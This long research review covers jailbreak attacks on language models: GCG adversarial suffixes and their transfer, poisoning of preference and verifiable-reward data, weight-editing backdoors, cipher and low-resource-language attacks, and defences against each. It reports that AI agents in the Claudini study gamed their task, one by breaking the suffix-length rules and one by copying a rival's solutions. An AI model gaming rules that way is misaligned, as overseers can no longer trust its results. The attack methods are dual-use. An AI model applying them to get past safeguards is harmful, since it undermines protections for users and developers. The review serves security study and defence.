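| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

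The paper's introduction summarises these results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only the rate for GPT-3.5 was close to that. In the last column, the attacker also gets several tries per request, and for PaLM 2 the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies was harmful.

Zou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which would make the two models unusually similar. They noted that Claude's chat interface seemed to screen prompts before they reached the model. Transfer improved during the first half of an optimisation run and then declined while the loss on the source models was still falling slightly, which suggests that the suffix had begun to overfit to those models.

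### What does a suffix do inside the model?

Arditi and colleagues found that a working suffix suppresses activity along the refusal direction, but their evidence came from one suffix on one small model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

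For each combination, they measured how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from refusal. If a is the activation for the plain request, a′ the activation with the suffix and r the refusal direction, then

push = a · r − a′ · r.

They also measured the orthogonal shift, which is how far the suffix moved the activation in directions perpendicular to r. For example, in two dimensions, suppose r is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (3, 4) to (1, 5). The push is 2 and the orthogonal shift is 1.

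Suffixes with more push were more likely to work on new requests in all four models. Ball and colleagues analysed push together with orthogonal shift and how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction. Push was the best predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where the plain request's activation of the refusal direction mattered more. Similarity of meaning between the original and new requests predicted very little, so a suffix built for one topic can work on a completely different one. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but succeeded on others.

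This account fits some models better than others. The three measurements explained about 69% of the variation in success for Qwen 2.5, but only 19% for Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward push directly. On Llama 3.2, the share of successful combinations rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% at the strongest settings. This supports the idea that push helps cause jailbreaks, though the gain was small and the success rate stayed very low.

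Language models use attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that GCG suffixes have an abnormally large share of the influence on the final tokens before the reply, and that this effect is strongest for suffixes that work on many requests. The paper proposes a defence that weakens the strongest of these influences. The defence lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 2%.

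*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) split activations into more specific features, some associated with harm and others with refusal. A few tokens in a suffix had an outsized effect on the refusal features. This effect was similar to that of suppressing the harm features directly, and once a suffix had largely suppressed the refusal features, suppressing the harm features as well added little. This suggests that a suffix works partly by stopping the model's representation of harm from triggering a refusal.

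### When do suffixes transfer?

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen transferred to Llama. If this holds more generally, it is a problem for attackers, who usually have to build suffixes on open models that are weaker than the closed ones they want to attack.

Hofer and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They built strings on Qwen3-4B that hijacked an agent doing simulated office tasks, kept the cases in which the attack had worked at least once, and tried the same strings on seven other models. Their strings surrounded the attacker's instruction instead of just following it, and the aim was prompt injection, but the search was GCG. The strings were either specific to one task or shared across tasks:

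| Target | Task-specific strings | Shared strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attack kept much of its success rate on a model from the same family nearly sixty times the size of the source model, but mostly failed on models from other developers. Similarity between the models therefore seems to matter more than size alone. The shared strings also transferred better than the task-specific ones to every larger Qwen model, even though they were less successful on the source model.

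These targets were leading models in 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The test also required the agent to carry out an exact action, which is harder to induce than a harmful answer of any kind. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary jailbreaks and found that they transferred more often. GCG suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 44.8% of requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 43.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 5.8% for Gemma 7B, an open model from 2024. These rates can include requests that the target would have answered without the suffix.

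### What have GCG's successors changed?

Many of GCG's successors change the objective, often because a safety-trained model is so unlikely to begin a reply with "Sure, here is". Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, instead sample replies from the model under attack, choose the one closest to a useful harmful answer and optimise the suffix towards it. They then sample again, so the target changes as the suffix improves. They report a 100% ASR on 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, while the best earlier method averaged 53.2% on four of them. But they measure success with their own scoring formula, which uses the same kinds of criteria as the one that selects the targets, so some of the advantage may come from optimising for that measure.

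Cakar and colleagues dropped the target opening and optimised against the refusal direction instead. After 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 91% of replies to their best version contained no stock refusal phrases, compared with 76% for GCG and 39% with no suffix. In this test, the suffixes mostly removed the stock refusals without producing harmful content. HarmBench's grading model classified only 1% of replies to the new attack as harmful, and none of the replies to GCG.

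Other methods change where the search starts. Since the first target token is the hardest to elicit, Liu and colleagues spend the first part of the search on that token alone and then optimise for the whole target. With the same total of 500 steps, this raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 19.5% to 39.0% on new requests. When they did the first part on Mistral, which divides text into tokens differently, the success rate on Llama was 28.9%. A suffix that fails to transfer directly can therefore still save an attacker work if the attacker has the second model's weights.

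Xiao and colleagues use the same update step as GCG but search more broadly. They make ten runs of 30 steps, pick the four most promising suffixes and continue each for 50 more, which totals the same 500 steps as a single GCG run. They choose suffixes partly by their loss on the requests that are hardest to jailbreak, because average loss can keep improving on requests where the suffix already works. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. When they picked the four suffixes by average loss and used the new criteria only to choose the final one, the rate still reached 65.2%, so GCG often seems to find better suffixes than the one it ends up with.

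I-GCG, which was meant to improve on GCG by using varied target templates and an easy-to-hard starting procedure, scored 29.8% in the same comparison before Xiao and colleagues broadened its search. This was lower than GCG's score. Rankings of these optimisers seem to depend heavily on the setup.

The extra tokens can also go elsewhere in the prompt. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) optimises them as a prefix, and the SlotGCG method searches for good places to insert them. Position can matter a lot. In one group of Hofer and colleagues' office tasks, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time with 30 tokens after the attacker's instruction, about 8% with 30 before it, and about 14% with 15 on each side.

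AmpleGCG replaces the search with a model trained on successful GCG suffixes to write new ones. Generating each new suffix takes little compute, but producing the training data takes many GCG runs. Other successors to GCG look for fluent suffixes that can pass a perplexity filter, or use genetic search, which needs no gradient.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

*Claudini* (March 2026) used AI agents to write the programs that search for suffixes. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, started with the code and results of 33 existing methods. It then repeatedly proposed a new optimiser, programmed it, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to decide what to try next.

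One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI. The attack succeeds if the suffix makes the classifier label a harmful request as safe. The test used 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that the agent hadn't seen. I-GCG, the best of the 33 earlier methods, succeeded on 19 of them (47.5%). The best optimisers from two independent runs of the agent succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%).

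A second experiment tested whether agents could write optimisers that work more widely. The agents developed them by trying to make three small models output random tokens, so the optimisers couldn't exploit the meaning of the target text. *Claudini* then tested the resulting programs on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist such attacks. The best programs succeeded every time, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time, even after automated tuning. Each program still needed the weights of Meta-SecAlign-70B to build its suffixes.

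The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get unstuck, such as randomly replacing some tokens when a search stops improving. Without the library of earlier methods, Claude did much worse, with a best loss of 2.12 on the random-token task instead of 0.12. The result is therefore better evidence that existing attacks had a lot of room for improvement than that agents can invent new ones.

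The agents also sometimes cheated. After about 95 attempts in one run, Claude began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and starting each search from its previous best answer. Its scores on the practice task improved greatly, but its success on unseen requests didn't. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked up a rival agent's solutions on the computers they shared and began to build on them.

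Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, wrote an optimiser about as good as Claude's, so the approach doesn't depend on a closed frontier model. *Claudini* argues that before calling a new defence robust, developers should test it against attacks that agents have tuned this way.

### How much does an attack cost, and who can run it?

Suffix optimisation is slow for an attack but takes little compute by the standards of AI research. Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip, to build a string for one task, and about 22 hours to build a string shared across 18 tasks. *Claudini* allowed 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per attack on the guard classifier. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish these in about 12 minutes.

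Cakar and colleagues reduced the time further with Soft-GCG. It assigns a probability to every token at each position and gradually sharpens these probabilities until one token dominates, which avoids much of the difficulty of working with discrete text. A run took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware. Under a lenient test that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, it succeeded 58% of the time on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 34% on the 4-billion version and never on the 12-billion version. The researchers had limited computing power, so a longer search might do better on the 12-billion version.

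An attacker who has the weights can still fail, even on a small model. In Ciosek and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B, released in 2024, on 49.4% of HarmBench requests, but against Qwen3-4B, released a year later, on only 5.0%.

The need for open weights is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation. GCG and the optimisers from *Claudini* require gradients from the model they attack, and suffixes found on open models no longer transfer reliably to closed ones. If random proposals do work as well as gradient-guided ones, the search would need only the probability of the target opening, which an attacker could get from a service that returned enough token probabilities.

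Attackers may also have better options than GCG. Hofer and colleagues compared it with TAP, a black-box method in which another language model writes and refines the attack in ordinary prose. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 23.0% for GCG, and took less than half as long. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded 4.5% of the time, against less than 1% for transferred GCG strings.

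## How can a jailbreak be planted during training?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data or weights, and afterwards only has to type the trigger to get past the model's refusals. Suffix optimisation, by contrast, starts from a finished model and has to search for text that works. The difficulties in planting a backdoor are getting access to the training and making the backdoor last through any later training by the developer.

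### What sets a jailbreak backdoor apart?

The trigger in a jailbreak backdoor bypasses the model's safety training, so the model follows whichever harmful request comes with it (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026, *Patcher*). An ordinary backdoor instead ties the trigger to one output or one kind of output, such as gibberish, a switch from English to German or a negative opinion of some company.

Suppose a model must never reveal the murderer in any detective novel, and the trigger is the word "marmalade". An ordinary backdoor might make it answer every prompt containing "marmalade" with "The butler did it". A jailbreak backdoor would make it name the right murderer in any novel the user asked about, including novels missing from the attacker's training examples. Without the trigger it would still refuse, and it would answer a harmless question about marmalade normally.

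An attacker who can fine-tune a model could also remove its refusals for everyone. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for under $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On 330 new harmful requests, the share of replies that a grading model gave its worst harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Shadow Alignment, another 2023 method, also uses a small number of harmful examples, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*. Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of replies given the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

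Any basic safety test will show that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but a backdoor can hide this by making the model comply mainly when a trigger is present. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with no trigger, and it complied with 91.8% of harmful test requests. They trained a second version on 100 harmful examples that contained a trigger and 100 refusals of requests that didn't. This version complied with 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The backdoor lowers the attacker's success rate by about a third, but a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a model almost as safe as the original.

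As a defence, developers can mix refusal examples into customers' fine-tuning data. Adding 100 of them to the open attack's data cut its success rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. In the backdoored version, similar examples helped the attacker by teaching the model when to keep refusing.

Someone who only wants harmful answers for personal use has little reason to hide anything, so removing refusals is simpler. A backdoor makes more sense when other people will test or run the model.

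### How does a dishonest annotator corrupt the reward model?

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their setup, which follows Anthropic's published method, an annotator writes a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply, sees two replies from a model and marks the less harmful one as better. The attacker adds a secret trigger to the end of the prompt and marks the more harmful reply as better.

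The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. Let r(p, x) be the reward it gives to reply x for prompt p. Normally,

r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful).

The attacker wants the trigger to reverse the inequality:

r(p + trigger, harmless) < r(p + trigger, harmful).

The training loss helps to explain how a few false labels can achieve this. For each comparison, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)),

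where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, a reward model already gives 2 points for refusing to name the murderer and −1 for naming him. An honest label agrees with these rewards, so the loss is only −log σ(3) = 0.05. A flipped label gives −log σ(−3) = 3.05, and its gradient with respect to the rewards is about 20 times as large. The reward model can bring down the loss on the flipped labels without raising it on the honest ones by learning that the trigger reverses the preference.

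Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator by editing about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published. They added a trigger to a random share of the prompts, swapped the labels on those comparisons, and then trained reward models based on Llama 2. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter reward model, meaning how often it scored the harmless reply above the harmful one.

| Comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
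|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 false labels, the reward model preferred the harmful reply more than half the time when the trigger was present. Reversing every judgement would give an accuracy of about 26%, so the reversal was nearly complete at 5%. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so the developer's usual tests would not have revealed the problem. Results were similar for the 13-billion-parameter model and for six other triggers, one of which was a single token.

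### Why did the backdoor need ten times as much poison to survive?

The developer then uses the reward model to train the chat model by reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr found that, for both model sizes, the backdoor emerged in the chat model only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, an attacker can write the harmful answers into the training data, but this isn't possible in reinforcement learning. The chat model must itself produce a harmful reply to a prompt with the trigger before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts contain the trigger and that the model answers 2% of those harmfully. Then only one reply in 10,000 teaches the model what the attacker wants. If 5% of prompts contain the trigger, it is one in 1,000. Safety training stays shallow partly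 because harmful replies are scarce, and the same scarcity makes this attack harder.

More poisoned data also widens the margin by which the reward model wrongly scores harmful replies above safe ones. Rando and Tramèr suggest that this kind of training tolerates some false labels because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

Two variations fit this explanation. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons was enough when the chat model was trained on the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. 3% was also enough when the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

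The 5% figure assumes that the developer doesn't check the labels and reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, both of which favour the attacker. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear in that stage. The resulting backdoor may also be fairly weak. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr had released, the trigger produced harmful answers to only 26.9% of requests.

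Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a backdoor from an earlier training stage if the planted behaviour happens to earn reward. The planted behaviour in their study wasn't a jailbreak.

### Does the share of poisoned data matter, or the number of samples?

An attacker can put harmful answers directly into supervised fine-tuning data instead of waiting for the model to produce them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much clean data it takes to dilute such an attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful questions, which were paired with harmful answers if they contained a trigger and with refusals if they didn't. Attack success depended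 mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

In the paper's better-known pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the poison's smaller share of their training data.

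But the backdoor in those pretraining experiments made the model produce gibberish, a behaviour the team chose because they could measure it without further training. Only the fine-tuning experiments tested compliance with harmful requests, and those varied the amount of clean data, not the size of the model. The paper therefore doesn't show that 250 documents can plant a jailbreak in a model of any size. The team also didn't test whether any of the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German.

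Applying the finding to annotators would also be a mistake. Rando and Tramèr thought the share of poisoned comparisons mattered more than the number of times the model saw them, because two passes with 3% of comparisons poisoned worked less well than one pass with 5%. Neither study held the number of flipped labels constant while adding honest ones, so it is unclear whether a developer with ten times as many comparisons would be ten times as hard to attack.

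The studies also differ on whether supervised fine-tuning alone can plant a universal jailbreak. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the backdoor didn't carry over to new requests without reinforcement learning. Both Qi and colleagues and Souly and colleagues got backdoors that carried over without it. One likely reason is that these two teams paired the trigger with openly harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr used whatever replies were already in Anthropic's data, many of them only slightly worse than the alternative.

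### Can a jailbreak backdoor start in pretraining?

Pretraining data is the easiest for an attacker to reach, because much of it comes from the public web. But the effect of the attacker's text has to last through all of the post-training that follows.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then put them through ordinary instruction and safety training on clean data. Three kinds of attack survived. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its private prompt, and the third, which needed no trigger, biased it towards certain products or false facts. The jailbreak backdoor didn't survive. Its trigger often made the poisoned models' text incoherent, but they gave no more unsafe answers than clean models did. The researchers suggest that their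 models may have been too weak to learn to give coherent harmful answers, which is a more complex behaviour.

Another possible reason is that safety training works directly against a jailbreak. It trains the model to refuse many harmful requests, but nothing in it discourages the model from producing gibberish after a strange string. A result from October 2026 is consistent with this. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, which isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. The backdoor survived clean post-training, and more often in larger models. With one of their two trigger types, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters and on 92.7% at 4 billion. If jailbreak backdoors follow the same trend, they may survive in today's much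 larger models despite the failure in 2024, but these experiments don't test that.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into the data for a large training run, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones are still there at the end.

### Verifiable rewards and edited weights

Developers now train models to reason partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether a maths answer is right or code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward, so there is no reward model for a dishonest annotator to corrupt. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted jailbreak backdoors by adding 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples, without touching the checking program. They did this with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three kinds of task. With the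 trigger, the models gave harmful answers 60–76% of the time, compared with 9–25% before the training. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as models trained on clean data, and they improved just as much at the task.

Rando and Tramèr had more difficulty, although in both cases the attacker couldn't write the model's replies. Their attack flipped labels on existing conversations at random, whereas Guo and colleagues designed their prompts for this kind of training and picked the most effective ones by trying them on other models first. The 5% figure is therefore better read as what one simple attack needed than as a minimum for reinforcement learning in general.

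An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a jailbreak backdoor without poisoned training data. Researchers developed model editing to correct single facts in a model without retraining it. In *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*, Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) adapted it into JailbreakEdit, which plants a backdoor in minutes with one change to the weights. The trigger worked on more than 61% of harmful prompts in every model they attacked and on 90% in the best case. They tested open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, all of them old by 2026 standards.

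### Which defences remove a backdoor?

A defender usually has the suspect model but not the trigger or the poisoned data. One option is to realign the model by fine-tuning it again on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another defence, BEEAR, relies on the observation that a trigger shifts the model's internal state in a fairly consistent direction. It searches for such a shift and trains the model to behave safely despite it. CROW assumes that a trigger disturbs the normal consistency between one layer and the next, so it trains the model to keep its layers consistent under perturbations to its internal state. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them.

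Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared these defences on several earlier backdoors. The table shows attack success rates with the trigger present. The first two backdoors are in Llama 3.1-8B. "Long Trigger" is a 2024 method designed to survive realignment. The Sleeper Agents backdoor, also from 2024, is in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the researchers tested it on coding and cybersecurity requests.

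| Defence | Simple fine-tuning backdoor | Long Trigger | Sleeper Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 97.1% | 93.2% |
| Realignment | 0.0% | 14.4% | 92.0% |
| BEEAR | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| CROW | 7.2% | 75.5% | 59.5% |
| Pruning | 74.0% | 85.6% | 0.0% |

Realignment cut Long Trigger from 97.1% to 14.4% but hardly affected Sleeper Agents. Pruning did the opposite, so a defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present can't count on either. BEEAR did best on these three, but it left a fourth attack, a version of JailbreakLoRA, at 89.9%. That attack also got harmful answers to 98.1% of requests without the trigger, so it was closer to removing refusals outright than to a backdoor. Two measures that take less compute, storing the weights at lower precision and changing how the model picks its tokens, did little against either of the Llama backdoors in the table.

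BEAT tries to detect prompts that contain a trigger while the model is in use, without changing the model. It looks for the trigger's effect on the output probabilities. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms and one set of probing requests, it caught 98% of triggered prompts for Sleeper Agents and all of them for Rando and Tramèr's backdoor, but only 32% for Long Trigger. With another set of requests, it caught at most 5% for each, so a good result on one set is weak evidence of how well BEAT would work in deployment.

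In the same November 2026 paper, Zhang, Sun and colleagues introduced a new backdoor that withstood all seven defences they tested. Much heavier retraining or pruning suppressed it, but also greatly reduced the model's general ability.

Some protection is possible before training starts. For preference data, one person could write the prompts and another compare the replies, which would make it harder for a single annotator to carry out the whole attack. Rando and Tramèr mention this arrangement but didn't test it. Simply filtering out harmful prompts won't work, because safety training needs them. For fine-tuning services, the provider can screen what customers upload. In 2023, OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 gave all 100 its worst score when they asked it to judge them, so better screening was available. But they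 also removed most of a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples that neither GPT-4 nor the other moderation tools they tried flagged as harmful.

### Can a developer repair a model from one reported failure?

Patcher (Gao et al., June 2026) looks for the trigger itself, starting from less information than realignment or BEEAR might seem to need. The defender has one reported prompt and the unsafe reply it produced, and doesn't know whether a backdoor or an ordinary weakness in safety training was responsible.

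Patcher first estimates which words in the prompt caused the reply. It takes GCG's loss L, with the reported reply in place of the target opening, and computes the size of the gradient with respect to the embedding eᵢ of each token i in the prompt:

Sᵢ = ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖.

A high score means that a small change to the token would strongly affect the probability of the reply. Patcher uses this gradient to find a trigger that is already in the prompt, whereas GCG uses a similar one to build a suffix. If the reported prompt were "Tell me who did it marmalade", the first five words might score between 0.1 and 0.4 and "marmalade" 2.9. A clustering algorithm splits the scores into a low group and a high group, and the tokens in the high group become the suspected trigger, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger's length.

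In the second step, Patcher briefly fine-tunes the model to refuse other harmful requests, both with and without the suspected trigger inserted. It also penalises changes in how the model responds to harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, so that the repair doesn't damage the model's usefulness or its existing resistance to jailbreaks.

Gao and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each combined with four ordinary tasks. The method cut attack success from 91–99% to 0–5% and lowered task accuracy by at most five percentage points. Between 81% and 91% of the tokens it selected belonged to the trigger, and the wrongly selected ones did little harm, so the method doesn't have to find the trigger perfectly.

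Gao and colleagues compared Patcher with other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, which never brought attack success below 78%. This looks inconsistent with Zhang, Sun and colleagues' finding that realignment completely eliminated a simple backdoor. The two teams used different training data for the repair, and Gao and colleagues also planted their backdoors with 5,000 poisoned examples, half of the fine-tuning set, which may have made them unusually hard to remove. Poisoning that much of the data is unrealistic for most attackers. It might also make the trigger stand out more, in which case Patcher could have more trouble with a subtler backdoor.

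Patcher needs the model's weights and 300 clean examples, and the tests covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The November backdoor withstood seven defences, but Patcher wasn't one of them, so its effect on that attack is unknown. Patcher also depends on someone reporting the failure. The person who sees a jailbreak backdoor's harmful reply is usually the attacker, who won't report it, so the report would more likely come from a guard classifier or an employee reading logs.

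### How realistic is each route?

Attackers face a trade-off between access and effectiveness. Anyone can put text on the public web, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues calculate that tampering with Wikipedia alone could poison up to 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. That is more than the 0.1% they used, at which their jailbreak backdoor didn't survive safety training. Poisoning fine-tuning data works much better, but these datasets are smaller, and developers often check them by hand. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply this data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.

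Planting a jailbreak as an annotator looks difficult at present. One person would have to supply about one in twenty of the comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr call probably impractical. It would be easier if a developer trained automatically on user ratings from a chat product, because one attacker could then submit ratings from many accounts.

Training with verifiable rewards may be easier to poison. The attacker needs to plant only a couple of hundred prompts in a collection of maths or coding problems, and developers often take such collections from public sources. The developer would still have to use the poisoned collection without inspecting it closely, and the experiments only tested models of up to 14 billion parameters.

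Editing the weights is technically the easiest route, since anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload the result, or sell access to it through an API. Persuading others to use the altered copy instead of the original is harder. An attacker who can edit a model doesn't need a backdoor to get harmful answers from it. The backdoor is useful only if a company builds a product on the altered model and the attacker wants to misuse that product, for example to embarrass the company or to reach tools and data connected to the model.

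Customers of a fine-tuning service control all of the fine-tuning data and also use the resulting model, so they would plant a backdoor to get past the provider's safety checks. Qi and colleagues used a backdoor to reduce the visible failure rate from 91.8% to 4.2%, which suggests that this could work against a provider that tests only with plain requests.

Researchers planted all the jailbreak backdoors described here, so the results show what attackers could do, not how often anyone has done it. A real backdoor would be hard to find because the model refuses normally for everyone who doesn't know the trigger, and its scores on general tests barely change. If the trigger can be any word or phrase, searching for it by trial and error is impractical. Defenders would have to use methods like BEEAR, which look for the trigger's effects inside the model, or happen to find a harmful reply in the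 logs.

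## Why do ciphers, encodings and rare languages get past refusals?

A cipher attack uses a fixed rule to rewrite a request into a form that the model can decode but that its safety training, or the product's filters, didn't cover. This makes the family the textbook case of mismatched generalisation. The same rule works on any request, so the attacker doesn't have to search for new text each time. The attack requires only a chat window, whereas planting a backdoor requires some influence over the model's training.

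### What a filter sees and what a model recovers

ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. It turns "name the capital of France" into "anzr gur pncvgny bs Senapr". A keyword filter that blocks prompts containing "France" would find no match in the coded version and let it through. A model that learned ROT13 in pretraining can still decode the sentence and answer "Paris". If the prompt also asks for a reply in ROT13, the model writes "Cnevf", which a keyword filter on replies would miss too.

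In the notation used earlier, the transformation T applies an encoding rule E to the request P, usually with some instructions around it. The attacker then decodes the reply, E⁻¹(R). Many rules will do:

| Kind of rewriting | What the harmless request becomes | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter cipher (ROT13) | anzr gur pncvgny bs Senapr | Shift the letters back |
| Base64 | bmFtZSB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U= | Convert the characters back into text |
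| Rare language (here Swahili) | taja mji mkuu wa Ufaransa | Understand the language |
| Picture made of characters | "name the capital of", then FRANCE drawn in asterisks | Recognise the shapes of the letters |
| Code-shaped request | A short program that stores the words in reverse order | Work out what the program puts together |
| Mapping taught in the prompt | aemn thn cepitel of Freacn | Learn from examples that a→e, e→n and n→a |

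### Letter ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced CipherChat in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023). It has the model hold a conversation in a cipher. The prompt explains the cipher and gives three coded examples of harmful answers before the coded request. They tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with 199 requests about crime, none of which drew an unsafe reply when asked in plain English. A reply counted as valid if it was natural and relevant.

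| Cipher | Valid replies, GPT-3.5 | Valid replies, GPT-4 | Unsafe replies, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe replies, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Caesar (letters shifted by three) | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| ASCII character codes | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

SelfCipher tells the model that the conversation is in cipher, but the examples and the request are in plain English. It worked about as well as the real ciphers, while the same harmful examples without that instruction drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 only 1.0% of the time. Replacing the harmful examples with harmless ones also lowered GPT-4's unsafe rate, from 68.3% to 2.0% with ASCII and from 73.4% to 25.6% with Caesar, but only from 55.3% to 39.7% with Morse. Hiding the request therefore explains only part of CipherChat's success, and with ASCII perhaps very little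 of it.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little text for models to train on, even if it has many speakers. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Bengali falls below it despite having, by their count, 285 million native speakers.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back. Under 1% of the requests worked in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of these four languages, so the attacker gets four tries at each request.

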